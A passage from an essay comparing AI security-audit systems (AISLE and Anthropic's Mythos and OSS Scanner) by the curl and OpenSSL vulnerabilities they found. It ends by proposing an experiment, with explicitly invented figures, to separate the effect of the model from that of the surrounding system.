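Fort argues that the comparison was unusually clean because Stenberg published Mythos's result of zero new findings before AISLE ran its system. That rules out choosing a favourable baseline afterwards. But Mythos got this result after the maintainers had fixed its earlier findings. Nobody has published how often Mythos ran, with what instructions or at what cost. AISLE's costs and its employees' hours are also unknown.

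The release contained ten CVEs. Three were already waiting and AISLE found six, so at least one other searcher also found one.

The August reports also appear to be the start of a longer effort. In October AISLE published a post titled *One AISLE curl Audit Produced 24 CVEs. 18 Ship Today*. The other six CVEs match the number from August. *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs* (2026), a company announcement, adds that Stenberg had asked for a comprehensive review.

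In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits AISLE with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual has found. AISLE's own counts also total 35: five by early 2026, six in June, six in September and 18 in October. Stenberg also writes that "multiple engineers" spent a lot of time and energy on the project and that "a team of skilled humans" was behind the findings.

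Fort's definition of the system includes security expertise, so these people are part of it. This makes the thesis easier to defend, because any success not due to the model is credited to the system. It also makes the thesis less useful to a buyer who wants to know what the software would do without AISLE's staff.

### When Anthropic searched second

The order reversed in November. Curl had joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for flaws, and on the 5th it received 45 vulnerability reports. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on Stenberg's blog, the maintainers accepted five as Low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

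Anthropic found flaws after AISLE's audit, just as AISLE had found flaws after Mythos. Anthropic's yield was lower, at 11% compared with about 21% for AISLE in August, but curl had raised its standard for a Low-severity vulnerability in between.

The same service had already found the most serious flaw in curl's October release, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September, three weeks after AISLE's August reports. Curl's developers rated it High and brought the release forward by two weeks because of it, although AISLE had far more CVEs in that release than Anthropic.

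Between August and September, Anthropic went from an empty list to finding curl's worst flaw in years. This improvement would support Fort if the scanner used the same model as before, since it would have come from the system around the model, but it would support the other side if Anthropic had switched to a stronger model. Stenberg doesn't think the company has said which model the scanner uses.

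The OpenSSL results are similarly mixed. Fort has cited the April count, which favoured AISLE five to one, but in June Gaynor led seven to two. Gaynor sent those seven reports after AISLE had stopped sending its own, so the June count may mostly reflect who was searching at the time. The same objection applies to the April count and to FreeBSD, where Fort counts three vulnerabilities for each company that spring.

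### An experiment that would separate the two

To separate the system's effect from the model's, researchers would need to test each system with each model. Suppose they searched the same code four times, and the maintainers accepted these numbers of vulnerabilities. The figures are invented.

| | Widely available model | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt and basic tools | 4 | 10 |
| AISLE's analyzer | 12 | 14 |

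The average gain from each change would be:

System effect = [(12 − 4) + (14 − 10)] ÷ 2 = 6

Model effect = [(10 − 4) + (14 − 12)] ÷ 2 = 4

In this example, the system matters more. The stronger model finds six more vulnerabilities than the weaker one with the simple set-up, but only two more inside the analyzer. This result would suggest that a good system makes up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage. If Mythos instead gained more from the analyzer than the cheap model did, the best model would be worth even more to a company with a good system.

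All four searches would have to use the same version of the code. OpenSSL from autumn 2025 would be a good choice because later advisories list many flaws to check against. The models would have to predate those advisories and have no internet access. Otherwise, a model might reproduce a known flaw from memory, which is the reason Anthropic gives for testing Mythos on new flaws. Researchers testing newer models would have to use current code and wait for the maintainers to judge the findings.

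An equal budget could mean equal money or equal amounts of text for the models to process. Equal money favours cheap models, which can make many more attempts, and equal text favours strong ones, so the researchers should try both. They should test each at several budget sizes and count failed runs toward the budget.

The same reviewers should check the findings from all four searches, with a fixed number of hours for each and without knowing which search produced them. Otherwise, an expert who turned one system's vague finding into a usable report could make that system look better than it is. Maintainers would then judge the reports that passed review, and the researchers would publish both the accepted and the rejected ones.

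One library probably wouldn't be enough for the experiment. Counts of 14 and 10 differ by 4, less than the chance variation of about √(14 + 10) ≈ 4.9. With six times as many vulnerabilities, 84 and 60, the difference would be 24 and the chance variation about 12. The experiment would need several large projects, and maintainers willing to read all the reports.

Part of this question would be easier to test because AISLE now lets customers supply their own model, so it could run the analyzer with several models on the same code. It may already have much of the evidence in the private collection of past findings it uses to compare models.
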